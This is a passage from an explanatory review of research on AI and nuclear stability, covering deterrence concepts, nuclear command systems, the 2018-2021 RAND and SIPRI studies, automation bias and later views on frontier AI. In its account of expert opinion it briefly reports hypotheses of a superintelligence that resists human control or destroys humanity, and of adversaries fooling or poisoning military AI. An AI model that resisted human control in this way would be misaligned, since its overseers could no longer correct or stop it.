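# How research on AI and nuclear stability moved from narrow machine learning to general AI

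## Nuclear stability and the kinds of AI under discussion

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear stability ask whether advances in computing make nuclear war more or less likely. Nuclear states have used computers to warn of attack and pass on launch orders since the Cold War, but a distinct literature on AI dates only from about 2018, when progress in machine learning led analysts to ask what new software might do in satellites, submarines and command posts. They mostly considered specialised systems that make mistakes. From 2023 a second group of authors turned to general-purpose models, and to machines that might one day match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Whether conclusions about specialised, error-prone AI still hold for general AI depends on what "stability" means and on which kind of AI an author is discussing.

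### Retaliation and counterforce

Deterrence means dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening retaliation. Between nuclear states it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When both sides have this capability, neither can win by striking first, a condition called mutual assured destruction (MAD). Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, add that each side must recognise the other's capability, so MAD depends on what leaders believe as well as on what their forces can do.

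*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND Corporation study, describes mutual assured destruction (MAD) as a condition that both superpowers hoped to escape. Ronald Reagan called for a missile defence, and the Soviet Union built an elaborate civil defence programme. MAD also did little for allies. The United States had promised to defend western Europe even at the risk of nuclear war, but the promise was hard to believe when keeping it could mean America's own destruction. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, estimated that five per cent credibility was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took ninety-five per cent to reassure the Europeans. The United States built a huge stockpile to convince its allies, and its size made Soviet leaders suspect a plan to strike first.

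Counterforce is an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, meant to prevent or limit retaliation. Missile silos are fixed, and accurate weapons made them vulnerable long ago, so the United States, Russia and China put part of their arsenals on submarines and mobile launchers. An attacker has to find these and track them until a weapon arrives. Horowitz and colleagues argue that second-strike forces survive today largely because this is so difficult. Software that could pick launchers out of large amounts of sensor data therefore bears directly on deterrence, but a disarming strike would need the information in real time, and locating launchers in real time is much harder than finding them in week-old photographs.

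### Three kinds of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival nuclear states have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate in a crisis or race to build arms. Geist and Lohn divide it by time scale:

- First-strike stability exists when no state can attack out of the blue without significant fear of devastating retaliation.
- Crisis stability concerns confrontations such as those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, when leaders feel great pressure not to back down and may move nuclear forces about as signals.
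- Arms-race stability exists when neither side's military capabilities contain an inequality that the other could exploit, and it plays out over years.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) divide stability differently in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They use two parts: the absence of an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and the absence of an incentive to build up a nuclear force. This division is simpler, but it groups surprise attack with crisis, and a measure that helps with one can do harm in the other.

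The clearest case is large-scale automatic retaliation, which Geist and Lohn regard as ideal for first-strike stability but "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis. Suppose a computer will launch every surviving missile if it detects nuclear explosions at home and loses contact with the country's leaders. An enemy can no longer hope to escape retaliation by killing those leaders in a surprise attack, so first-strike stability improves. In a crisis, however, forces are moving, a communications link may fail for reasons unrelated to an attack, and one side may have used a single weapon by mistake or as a warning. Leaders need time to find out what happened and the freedom to stop, and automatic retaliation removes both.

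The Soviet Union reportedly considered such a machine. According to Geist and Lohn, it seems to have rejected the fully automatic version, nicknamed the Dead Hand, in favour of Perimetr, which would give launch authority to field commanders but always require a human decision. A false alarm in 1983 shows why the human decision matters. Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, reported five incoming American missiles with the highest confidence, and a launch system that acted on that alarm alone would have fired. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, put the odds of a real attack at about even and correctly reported a malfunction.

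Horowitz and colleagues use the term "accidental escalation" for an escalatory act that a state did not intend, such as one caused by a technical fault or human error. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts intentionally but unknowingly crosses a rival's red line. Better machinery might prevent much accidental escalation without reducing inadvertent escalation.

Less exotic choices have similar double effects. At the start of this century, Russia expected mobile missiles to secure its deterrent and planned to scrap its large silo-based ones. It then seems to have changed its mind because it feared for the mobile missiles' survival. It began work on a new silo missile, the Sarmat, which would be unlikely to survive a preemptive attack by itself. Geist and Lohn read this choice as a sign that Russia would launch while an attack is still under way. Such a posture makes retaliation more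 certain, but it also presses leaders to fire early in a crisis. Limited aims can also start arms races. The United States wants to track the mobile launchers of minor nuclear powers, and Russia and China fear that the same technology will mature into a threat to their own forces.

### The command system and where AI can enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people and systems that warn of attack, support decisions and carry launch orders. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to NC3: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces (which includes stopping a launch and preventing unauthorised use) and managing forces (their training, deployment and upkeep). All five are subject to the "always/never" requirement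 that operators must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and that no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. The two demands are in tension because anything that makes launching easier tends to make a mistaken launch easier too.

The US NC3 system combines old and new parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Infrared satellites detect a missile launch, and ground radars then track the missile. The warning system draws on two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, before officers tell the president whether an attack is occurring. If the command posts on the ground are gone, a modified Boeing 747 can serve as the president's command centre, and another aircraft relays orders to submarines. Other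 states organise their systems differently and use the term NC3 differently. In China, according to Su and colleagues, it refers primarily to the software of command-and-control systems, so a promise to keep AI out of "NC3" would cover different things in China and the United States.

Software can be used at many points in this chain, and early warning has relied on it for decades. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (SIPRI, 2024) describes early-warning programs that identify a launch and its trajectory and send the result to human operators for validation. More recent tools combine more data. Pathfinder, for example, can merge the output of more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for the North American Aerospace Defense Command (Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*).

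AI bears most directly on counterforce through intelligence. Programs that classify objects in satellite images could help analysts find silos, aircraft and mobile launchers, and SIPRI cites Indian plans for a fleet of 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites. Work on planning dates back to at least the late 1980s, when an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for crewed bombers to carry out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union's mobile missiles. Much of the current discussion of planning concerns decision-support software, which informs or advises human decision-makers but does not control weapons.

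Automated communications systems already help transmit launch orders, and language software might help rivals exchange messages in a crisis. Delivery vehicles can also be partly autonomous. Status-6, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone shown on television in November 2015, needs autonomy because radio contact is poor under water. Military AI can affect the nuclear balance without being part of a nuclear system, through conventional weapons that hunt submarines or strike launchers, and through missile defences.

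### From fixed rules to superintelligence

"AI" refers to very different things in this literature. The oldest is rule-based automation, in which programmers write if-then rules and the machine applies them. Such a system is fast and predictable in the situations its designers foresaw but often performs poorly in others. Horowitz and colleagues use "autonomous system" mainly in this sense, because they judged machine learning too immature for nuclear operations without human control. Some lessons from the early studies are therefore about rule-based software and apply to machine learning only by extension.

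Machine learning models are built from examples rather than hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm repeatedly processes a large set of examples and adjusts numbers called parameters until the model's outputs match the expected ones. The trained model then applies those parameters to new data. Deep learning, which does this with many-layered neural networks, drove the advances of the 2010s in recognising images, speech and signals. Narrow machine learning means systems trained in this way for one kind of task. For example, a program that identifies missile launchers in photographs cannot read a diplomatic cable. An enemy can exploit these systems by carefully altering inputs, which can cause a network to misidentify an object with high confidence, or by corrupting the training data, which can cause it to learn the wrong patterns.

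Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, today mostly built on large language models. These models are based on the transformer, a network design that Google introduced in 2017 and that improves predictably as developers add data and computing power. Developers first train a model on an enormous and varied body of material. They can then adapt it to a particular field with far less data, so it is easy to repurpose. Militaries have been slower than the laboratories to move to general-purpose models. In September 2025, Mishra and Reiner still described the AI entering NC3 as narrow, and they deliberately left human-level and superhuman AI out of their discussion.

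Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on whether the machine is compared with an ordinary person or an expert, and on whether the tasks include everything the mind does or only work at a computer. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) finds that states trying to regulate military AI also lack an agreed vocabulary. A forecast about AGI and deterrence means little unless the reader knows which definition of AGI it uses.

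Definitions of superintelligence also differ. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The theorists Geist and Lohn had in mind in 2018 went further and imagined abilities that humans could neither comprehend nor control. If a superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, no government could use it as an instrument of strategy. Under the 2025 definition, a government might be able to, which would make its effect on deterrence a practical question.

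The examples researchers cite show how far the technology has moved. In 2018 Geist and Lohn pointed to progress in machine vision and to AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the world champion at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Seven years later Mishra and Reiner described state-of-the-art AI as flexible tools that can plan, reason and carry out complex work on their own, and that can interpret text, images, audio and video together. Businesses were already using groups of these programs, each with its own speciality, to analyse large amounts of data and recommend decisions to executives. None of this shows how a model would perform in a missile-warning centre. The world has had few nuclear crises, as Su and colleagues point out, so developers have little history on which to train a system for the next one.

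### The main works in order

After the 2018 RAND study, SIPRI published the volume *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* in May 2019, and Horowitz and colleagues published their paper that December. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* followed in June 2020, and Hruby and Miller's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* in August 2021.

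McDonnell and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb*, and Alice Saltini's *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* appeared in 2023. Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* in June 2024, and SIPRI's background paper followed that September. *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in March 2025, Mishra and Reiner's primer in September 2025, and Su and colleagues' report in October 2025.

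## What the studies of 2018–2021 concluded, and why they set general AI aside

The early studies rest mainly on expert opinion. Governments published little about how they meant to use AI in their nuclear forces, and researchers could not run experiments on nuclear war, so they brought specialists together and asked for their judgement. RAND held three workshops in 2017 for Geist and Lohn's study. Horowitz and colleagues discussed an early draft of their paper at a workshop in January 2018, and SIPRI ran a two-year project with meetings in Europe, Asia and New York.

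### Three workshops and a horizon of 2040

Geist and Lohn wanted to know how AI might steady or upset the nuclear balance by 2040. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica on 1 May 2017. They started from the premise that world politics is easier to predict than AI, so they took four political scenarios and looked for places where AI would matter:

- The New START treaty, which then limited Russian and American strategic weapons, collapses, and Russia gains a significant lead by the early 2030s.
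- China gradually builds up to parity with the United States and Russia.
- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make India withdraw an invading force, and it works.
- A collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China.

The group assumed that future weapons would resemble those already in development, because militaries buy new weapons slowly while software can improve fast. Participants seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably make a future standoff less stable, though they also assumed that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counterpart.

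Nineteen people met in San Francisco on 25 May. Seven said they worked in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They disagreed about whether AI could find and target a rival's retaliatory forces. A subgroup dominated by nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. Another subgroup, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, thought it could not. In these systems, one neural network learns to produce increasingly realistic fakes by testing them against another. The subgroup thought that nearly all learning software could be fooled in similar ways, so a state could use such methods to hide its launchers.

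The last workshop, held in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June, had fifteen participants, including officials from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. Eight focused on nuclear issues and five on AI, mostly on the policy side. When the organisers asked how to protect nuclear forces against an AI used to find them, participants suggested attacking the sensors and communications links that feed it rather than the AI itself.

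Participants discussed arms control at both of the later meetings. In San Francisco, they seemed to agree that the treaties and norms that had held back nuclear proliferation could not do the same for military AI, because the two technologies are too different. Several AI researchers thought governments might build some kind of control regime around graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train neural networks, because only a few factories make them. Many others doubted it. In Arlington, most participants thought that controlling AI was neither feasible nor desirable, and many believed that it was either impossible or would take unacceptable measures such as interning AI researchers. They were more open to using AI to verify treaties. One subgroup suggested that a future AI could itself be the arms-control regime and rule on violations without human input.

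All of these discussions took place under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids identifying the speakers, so readers cannot tell how many people held a given view or how expert they were.

### Four futures and three schools of opinion

The participants knew of four accounts of where AI was heading. In the first, progress levels off once current techniques mature, perhaps because computer hardware stagnates. In the second, which Geist and Lohn call "limited breakout", a program that can rewrite itself improves very rapidly until it reaches the limits of its hardware, but still falls short of humans in some respects. In the third, which they considered arguably the most plausible reading of recent trends, AI improves in small steps that add up to something astonishing over two decades. The fourth is superintelligence.

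Geist and Lohn treated limited breakout and steady progress as the same case for nuclear purposes, since both lead to machines that are much better than people at some tasks, worse at others and still make mistakes. Experts disagreed about what such machines would mean, and Geist and Lohn grouped their views into three schools.

| School | If AI stalls | If AI advances but stays fallible | If superintelligence arrives |
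|---|---|---|---|
| Complacents | They think this likely | Too little data and too hard a problem, even for advanced AI | Unlikely, but probably safer than humans |
| Alarmists | They think this unlikely | Software that barely works would alarm rivals and could fail in use | Inevitable eventually, and likely to destroy humanity |
| Subversionists | Neutral | An enemy could make AI fail disastrously, or the power to do so could reassure | It would resist both subversion and human control |

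Complacents tended to be technologists. They doubted any AI could tell real launchers from decoys, even by 2040. They also thought judging whether a crisis was escalating was "AI-complete", meaning that a machine able to do it better than people would also outperform people generally. Geist and Lohn suspected that their workshops undercounted Complacents, because the engineers who attended were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues.

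Some Alarmists had personal experience of earlier attempts to write algorithms for nuclear decisions. The programs worked badly and took no account of the emotional and ethical side of the choice. Alarmists also pointed out that a system for tracking launchers does harm as soon as a rival believes it works, since the rival may then strike first or build more weapons.

The Subversionists' point can imply either more stability or less. If a state knows how to fool an enemy's tracking system, it can again trust that its missiles will stay hidden, which restores stability. But if it thinks it can fool the enemy's *warning* system, it may decide that a surprise attack is possible.

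### Why superintelligence dropped out

Geist and Lohn concluded that superintelligence had "only limited relevance" to the future of nuclear war. They drew on Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, who believes that an AI able to improve itself might reach superhuman intelligence within hours or minutes while making few or no mistakes. On this view, a benevolent superintelligence would solve all of humanity's problems, including nuclear war. Any other superintelligence would destroy humanity, through malice or as a side effect, and nuclear strikes would be only one of its many possible methods. In either case, nuclear strategy would become trivial, because it would hardly matter how many submarines a country keeps at sea. Geist and Lohn added that most AI experts did not seem to regard superintelligence as imminent or inevitable.

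The argument works for an AI that nobody controls. But if one government had a general AI that followed orders and its rival had nothing comparable, the AI could search for the rival's launchers, look for weaknesses in its command network and help to design better missile defences. It would give one state an advantage over another, which is the ordinary subject of nuclear strategy, rather than save or destroy humanity. Geist and Lohn's scheme has no column for that outcome.

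"How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?" came close to considering general AI. Its limited breakout case allows for a large and sudden jump, and it describes AI that "far exceeds human capacity" in increasingly complex tasks. But it treats fallibility as the defining feature of these cases and examines only two applications in detail, tracking mobile launchers and advising leaders. The assumption made in Santa Monica that the forces of 2040 would look much like those in development in 2017 narrowed the discussion further, because it left out the question of what happens when AI speeds up the invention of new weapons.

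The Complacents' position also depends on leaving out general AI. They expected AI to change little because a machine that could judge escalation better than people would have to be generally intelligent. If somebody builds such a machine before 2040, their own argument would imply a large effect, though their doubts about decoys and missing data might still hold.

Other authors set general AI aside because they thought more pressing problems came first. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, a short article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lohn and Geist (2018) wrote that current AI was specialised and far from becoming self-aware and turning on its creators. They put machines that could act as strategists in a nuclear conflict "far off in the future". Horowitz and colleagues thought Elon Musk's warnings of a third world war brought on by runaway AI were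 exaggerated and distracted from how automation might change warfare. They also did not expect risk-averse bureaucracies to rush machine learning into nuclear operations. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) summarised the broad view of 14 experts from Europe, Russia and the United States that policymakers should worry less about a superintelligence that resists human control than about armed forces that overlook the limits of the AI they already have.

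### Misplaced trust

The studies therefore concentrated on fallible machines that people might believe. Geist and Lohn thought the United States was unlikely to let a computer control its launchers, but an AI could influence a nuclear decision by giving advice. Developers whose program had already beaten the world's best Go player were moving on to StarCraft, a computer game with armies, supply lines and a range of strategies that is hard to specify. It seemed reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI might play parts of a military wargame at a superhuman level. Commanders would then probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. Some workshop participants were sure that people would never let a computer sway a decision about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine getting used to it. Participants seemed to divide by age, and the younger generation will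 be in charge by 2040.

Geist and Lohn saw two reasons why AI's success at games or everyday tasks might not carry over to nuclear war. The first is the shortage of real data, which also limits human advisers and which simulations and exercises might ease. The second is that an enemy can gain from misleading the AI, whereas nobody involved gains from giving a driver the wrong route. In a crisis, an opponent might arrange its forces or public statements to lead the AI to the conclusion the opponent wants, perhaps without access to the system, and testers cannot anticipate every such trick. The opponent might even believe it had found a pattern of launches that the AI would classify as harmless.

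Horowitz and colleagues supplied better evidence on trust, though none of it concerned AI advice on nuclear war. In flight-simulator experiments, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid tended to make more mistakes than people without one. They missed problems that the aid failed to flag, and followed it even when their training suggested that the aircraft might be in danger. Psychologists call this automation bias. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans made the final decision to fire in both cases, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators described a culture of "trusting the system without question".

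The closest nuclear precedent is VRYAN, a computer program that the Soviet leadership ordered from the KGB. It compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to show when the Soviet Union would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to feed it information that matched what their superiors already believed about American intentions, and its assessments then reinforced those beliefs. Soviet fear of an attack peaked in 1983 during Able Archer, a NATO command exercise, when Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it suspected that the exercise was the start of an attack. A more capable program would not have fixed the problem, because the fault lay with the data and the people who read the results.

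People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which participants preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better, and lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the humans after a mistake. Leaders would find it hard to judge how much to trust a system, because they would have no record of how it performs in a real crisis, and years of accuracy in peacetime might make them overconfident.

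Design can help a little. The screen in front of Petrov in 1983 displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had only measured a flash. Displaying "flash" instead would have made it clearer that someone still had to interpret the signal, but it would have added a step when time was short.

### Frightened states take more risks

Horowitz and colleagues, who mostly had rule-based software in mind, examined early warning and nuclear command, the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and conventional autonomous weapons. They expected that a government sure of its ability to retaliate would see little benefit in faster or more automated systems and would not think them worth the risk of an accident. A government that feared losing that ability might decide otherwise.

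The studies' most striking example is Perimetr, the Soviet Union's semi-automatic retaliation system. By most accounts, once officers had switched it on in a crisis, sensors would monitor for the light, radiation and shock of nuclear explosions. If they detected any, the system would check for contact with the General Staff, wait between fifteen minutes and an hour, and then pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. The Soviet Union did not tell the Americans about Perimetr, although a deterrent seems to require that the adversary know about it. According to former Soviet officers, it was meant to influence Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow anyway. A risky system could therefore be intended to encourage caution, and a rival could easily misread it.

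American officials worry most about false alarms from warning systems, while Chinese officials are more afraid that a system will miss a real attack, because they doubt their early warning and fear a disarming strike. According to Horowitz and colleagues, this is partly why China has invested heavily in decision support that could help its forces recognise an attack sooner.

The same split appears in plans for uncrewed nuclear bombers. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who led the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, wanted to keep a human aboard the new B-21 bomber, especially for nuclear missions. In 2012 a Russian air force general had said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Such an aircraft could stay up for days, while the longest B-2 missions had lasted about 40 hours, and a force that spends more time in the air is harder to destroy. But there would be no one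 on board to take physical control of the weapons. Operators also lose uncrewed aircraft, as when an American stealth drone came down in Iran in 2011, and a third party might hack one to start a war between two countries.

Status-6, the Russian underwater drone, carries a different risk. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait. If Russia could not recall it, the two governments might be trying to end a war while a nuclear weapon was still on its way. Horowitz and colleagues also thought it would improve Russia's deterrent only marginally, because a torpedo cannot reach inland targets.

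Conventional autonomous weapons could increase the nuclear danger by making wars faster and more one-sided. A country that fears losing before its leaders can react might delegate launch authority to field commanders or use nuclear weapons early. Russian strategists wrote in 2009 that robotic systems might one day rival nuclear weapons in battlefield efficiency. But commercial technology spreads quickly, and if robots narrowed the gap between strong and weak armies, the weaker ones might rely less on nuclear weapons.

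The claim about frightened states is plausible, and the cases fit it, but Horowitz and colleagues used them as illustrations and did not test the claim by systematically comparing secure and insecure states. They concluded that it remained to be seen whether automation would on balance help or harm nuclear stability, but that the potential risks were large.

### How AI might help

RAND's participants agreed that the riskiest period comes immediately after AI gains a new capability, such as tracking launchers or advising on escalation. Users do not yet know how the system fails, and rivals do not know what it can do. If the capability arrives in peacetime, developers may have time to make it more reliable or learn its limits before a crisis. Geist and Lohn argued that it would eventually make fewer errors than humans and become stabilising.

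The most obvious benefit is more reliable early warning, which would reduce the danger of retaliation for an attack that never happened. Better intelligence could also help. If no state could prepare an attack in secret, allies would need less reassurance, the United States could keep a smaller arsenal, and its adversaries would have less to fear. Geist and Lohn wrote that this would require all sides to have equivalent intelligence and benign intentions, and officials' confidence in the system to be justified. They also warned that an aggressor who trusted the system's predictions of escalation might take provocative steps that uncertainty would otherwise have prevented.

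The boldest idea in these studies was to share an AI adviser's algorithm with the enemy. Good security practice already assumes that an enemy will obtain the algorithm, so a system fit for use should withstand exposure. Sharing would let each side see what the other would treat as escalation, which might make miscalculation nearly impossible. But an adversary could also use that knowledge to go right up to the threshold, or to look for ways to trick the system.

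Horowitz and colleagues suggested more practical uses. Drones that stay aloft for long periods could relay orders if an enemy disabled the satellites, and automated analysis could help officers pick out threats and false cues from large amounts of sensor data.

### SIPRI's regional studies

SIPRI followed its Euro-Atlantic volume with others on East Asia (October 2019) and South Asia (April 2020), which brought in more views from outside the United States. Contributors to the Euro-Atlantic volume emphasized brittleness most. According to Boulanin, a machine-learning system may fail spectacularly when its task or surroundings differ slightly from those it was trained on, and an adversary might defeat it by using a simple trick to fool its sensors. Some contributors feared that nuclear states would lower their safety standards anyway to keep up with competitors.

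Boulanin also explained that perceptions matter especially with AI because it is software, which leaves a rival little to measure. A state might change its nuclear doctrine or field untested technology merely because it believes that another state's AI could defeat its retaliation.

The project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), took this further and covered the military plans of eight nuclear-armed states. A rival's investment in AI, even for purposes unrelated to nuclear weapons, could cause insecurity before the technology was ready. The report expected nuclear forces to adopt AI slowly, and the effects to depend on which side gained from it. AI that strengthened a dominant power could further weaken a vulnerable rival's deterrent, while AI that strengthened the weaker side could restore mutual vulnerability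 and so stability. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone as the deciding cause of nuclear use. Political tension, poor communication and badly signalled intentions would matter at least as much.

SIPRI's researchers were more hopeful about remedies than RAND's participants. Boulanin and colleagues recommended that states discuss and agree on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces, and the 2019 volume had raised the possibility of a legally binding agreement to keep launch decisions under human control. This does not flatly contradict the scepticism in Arlington, because a government can promise not to use AI for a particular purpose without trying to restrict the technology itself, although verifying such a promise is a separate problem. Petr Topychkanov, who co-wrote the report, cautioned in a SIPRI press release against overestimating the danger of AI, but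 also against underestimating "the risk of doing nothing".

### The eight earlier conclusions

1. **Perceived capability can destabilise as much as real capability.** Geist and Lohn, Horowitz and colleagues and both SIPRI studies agree on this. The support is expert judgement plus history, notably the arms competition over missile defences that did not work.

2. **Hunting mobile launchers stays hard.** Geist and Lohn drew on a RAND calculation, the only quantitative model behind any of the eight conclusions, but the research was unpublished. Horowitz and colleagues reached a similar view by argument and extended it to submarines. They were answering the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who believe that better sensors and accuracy are making nuclear forces much easier to destroy.

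3. **AI will advise rather than launch, and misplaced trust is the danger.** The forecast about advice comes mainly from Geist and Lohn and is expert judgement. The danger of misplaced trust has the best empirical support of the eight, thanks to the experiments and accidents that Horowitz and colleagues collected, though almost none of it concerns nuclear decisions.

4. **Adversaries can subvert AI.** All the studies support this. Researchers had repeatedly fooled image classifiers in the laboratory and had shown how to corrupt training data. Nobody had shown the same against a working nuclear warning system.

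5. **Risk peaks just after a capability arrives.** This rests on agreement among Geist and Lohn's workshop participants, with no data behind it.

6. **AI can also stabilise.** Geist and Lohn, Horowitz and colleagues, and Boulanin and colleagues all say so. Their case consists of plausible mechanisms, most of which depend on restraint or good design.

7. **AI itself can hardly be put under arms control.** The source is the majority opinion at Geist and Lohn's workshops, over the dissent of some AI researchers who thought that chips might offer a way. SIPRI's proposals concern limits on particular uses.

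8. **Superintelligence matters little to nuclear strategy.** Geist and Lohn reached this by assuming a superintelligence that no state controls, and Boulanin reported a similar ranking of priorities among his contributors. It has the weakest support of the eight, because neither source tested the case of a superintelligence under one government's control.

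## The view that frontier AI changes the details but not the framework

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the early study *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, both returned to the subject after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and kept most of their earlier conclusions. They accept that AI has improved a great deal, but they still think its effect on nuclear war depends mainly on how armed forces use it and on whether governments trust their ability to retaliate.

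This position is more hopeful than most. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, used a chatbot to search for work published since 2022 and, excluding articles by the US military, found mostly negative views about applying AI to nuclear weapons systems. This is a rough measure of opinion, but Horowitz likewise called the belief that AI could improve stability by far the minority view in a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026).

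### Why nuclear forces may adopt AI slowly

Horowitz (2026), who directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that many warnings about AI assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Militaries want their weapons to work, so they test them before fielding them, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the United States. Leaders also want the final say over escalation, which they would lose if they handed a launch decision to a machine.

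Nuclear officials also have more familiar concerns. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at the US National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that colleagues asked why they needed to discuss AI when they had so many other problems. They were trying to work out how many more weapons the country needed, and large modernisation programmes were running into trouble.

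The best recent evidence on the Pentagon's use of AI is *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), a June 2026 review of their article from two years earlier. Scharre and Depp report that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat". Some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

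The Pentagon is slow to put AI into its nuclear forces but much quicker elsewhere, and nuclear and conventional systems are hard to separate. Horowitz told the Texas National Security Review that nuclear command relies partly on the same sensors as conventional forces. AI will therefore reach early warning even if a government excludes it from dedicated nuclear systems. He also complained that the Pentagon was "slow to scale" AI that works and said it was time to accelerate. In January 2026 the department published an "AI-First" strategy that presents adoption as a race. Officials, and in many cases Horowitz himself, want to overcome the slowness that reassures these authors.

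Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the most general claim about speed in a paper introducing a project on nuclear risk reduction. It holds that progress in AI matters less than how quickly militaries can absorb it, and that they do so slowly. An agreement reached now would therefore cover capabilities that will keep changing for years rather than months. Horowitz directs the centre, so the paper is not independent support for his essay.

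### The risk depends on the task

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) see benefits in some uses of AI and dangers in others. AI could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient, and both would strengthen deterrence. But they want the United States to renounce both nuclear-armed drones that can return to base and any "dead hand" launch system that relies on algorithms.

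They object to nuclear-armed drones because a drone can be sent on patrol before anyone has decided to carry out a nuclear strike, whereas a ballistic missile is launched only after that decision. Until the decision comes, whoever sent the drone must rely on its software and radio link, which can fail. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from southern Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact with it.

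Depp and Scharre also think that the American promise to keep a human "in the loop" leaves too much open, because it does not specify whether a person may simply pass an algorithm's recommendation on to the president or must first examine the data and form a judgement. They ask whether the United States should require two independent algorithms, trained on different data, just as it already requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. In 2026 they described nuclear states' progress on human control as modest, although China had publicly endorsed the principle in November 2024.

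The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting in Washington on 10 February 2026, where more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks discussed the same question. Participants thought it unhelpful to be simply for or against AI in nuclear systems, since parts of those systems already use it. They sorted its possible uses into eight groups. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had rated many of these uses in a paper written for the meeting.

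| Use | What AI might do | How risky it seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Help simulate nuclear explosions and the ageing of warheads | Lower, according to participants |
| Situation monitoring | Combine sensor data and warn of launches | Long thought the added risk of false alarms modest |
| Decision-making | Advise the president or commanders | Potentially extreme, according to participants |
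| Planning | Draft plans, sort satellite images, route bombers | Towards the lower end, according to Long |
| Communications | Route messages and restore broken links | Towards the lower end, according to Long |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Predict when equipment will fail | Modest or negligible, according to Long |
| Force management | Handle logistics and readiness | Modest or negligible, according to Long |
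| Force direction | Anything from keeping orders moving to launching weapons | Long thought redesigning an attack in real time very risky |

These are opinions, and the categories are less separate than they look. Long described how the Black Book, the American president's binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, might develop into a decision aid. Officials could put it on a tablet, then add links to other databases. The software might next offer information the president seemed to want but had not asked for, and finally recommend a course of action. Each step could seem reasonable, but together they would turn a reference book into an adviser. Partly for this reason, the Federation suggests that agencies require new tests and authorisation before a support tool moves into a more sensitive role.

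### How trust and performance change over time

Horowitz's essay explains why AI might harm stability at one time and help it at another. His model compares how well a technology works with how well people think it works. He expects the relationship to pass through three stages.

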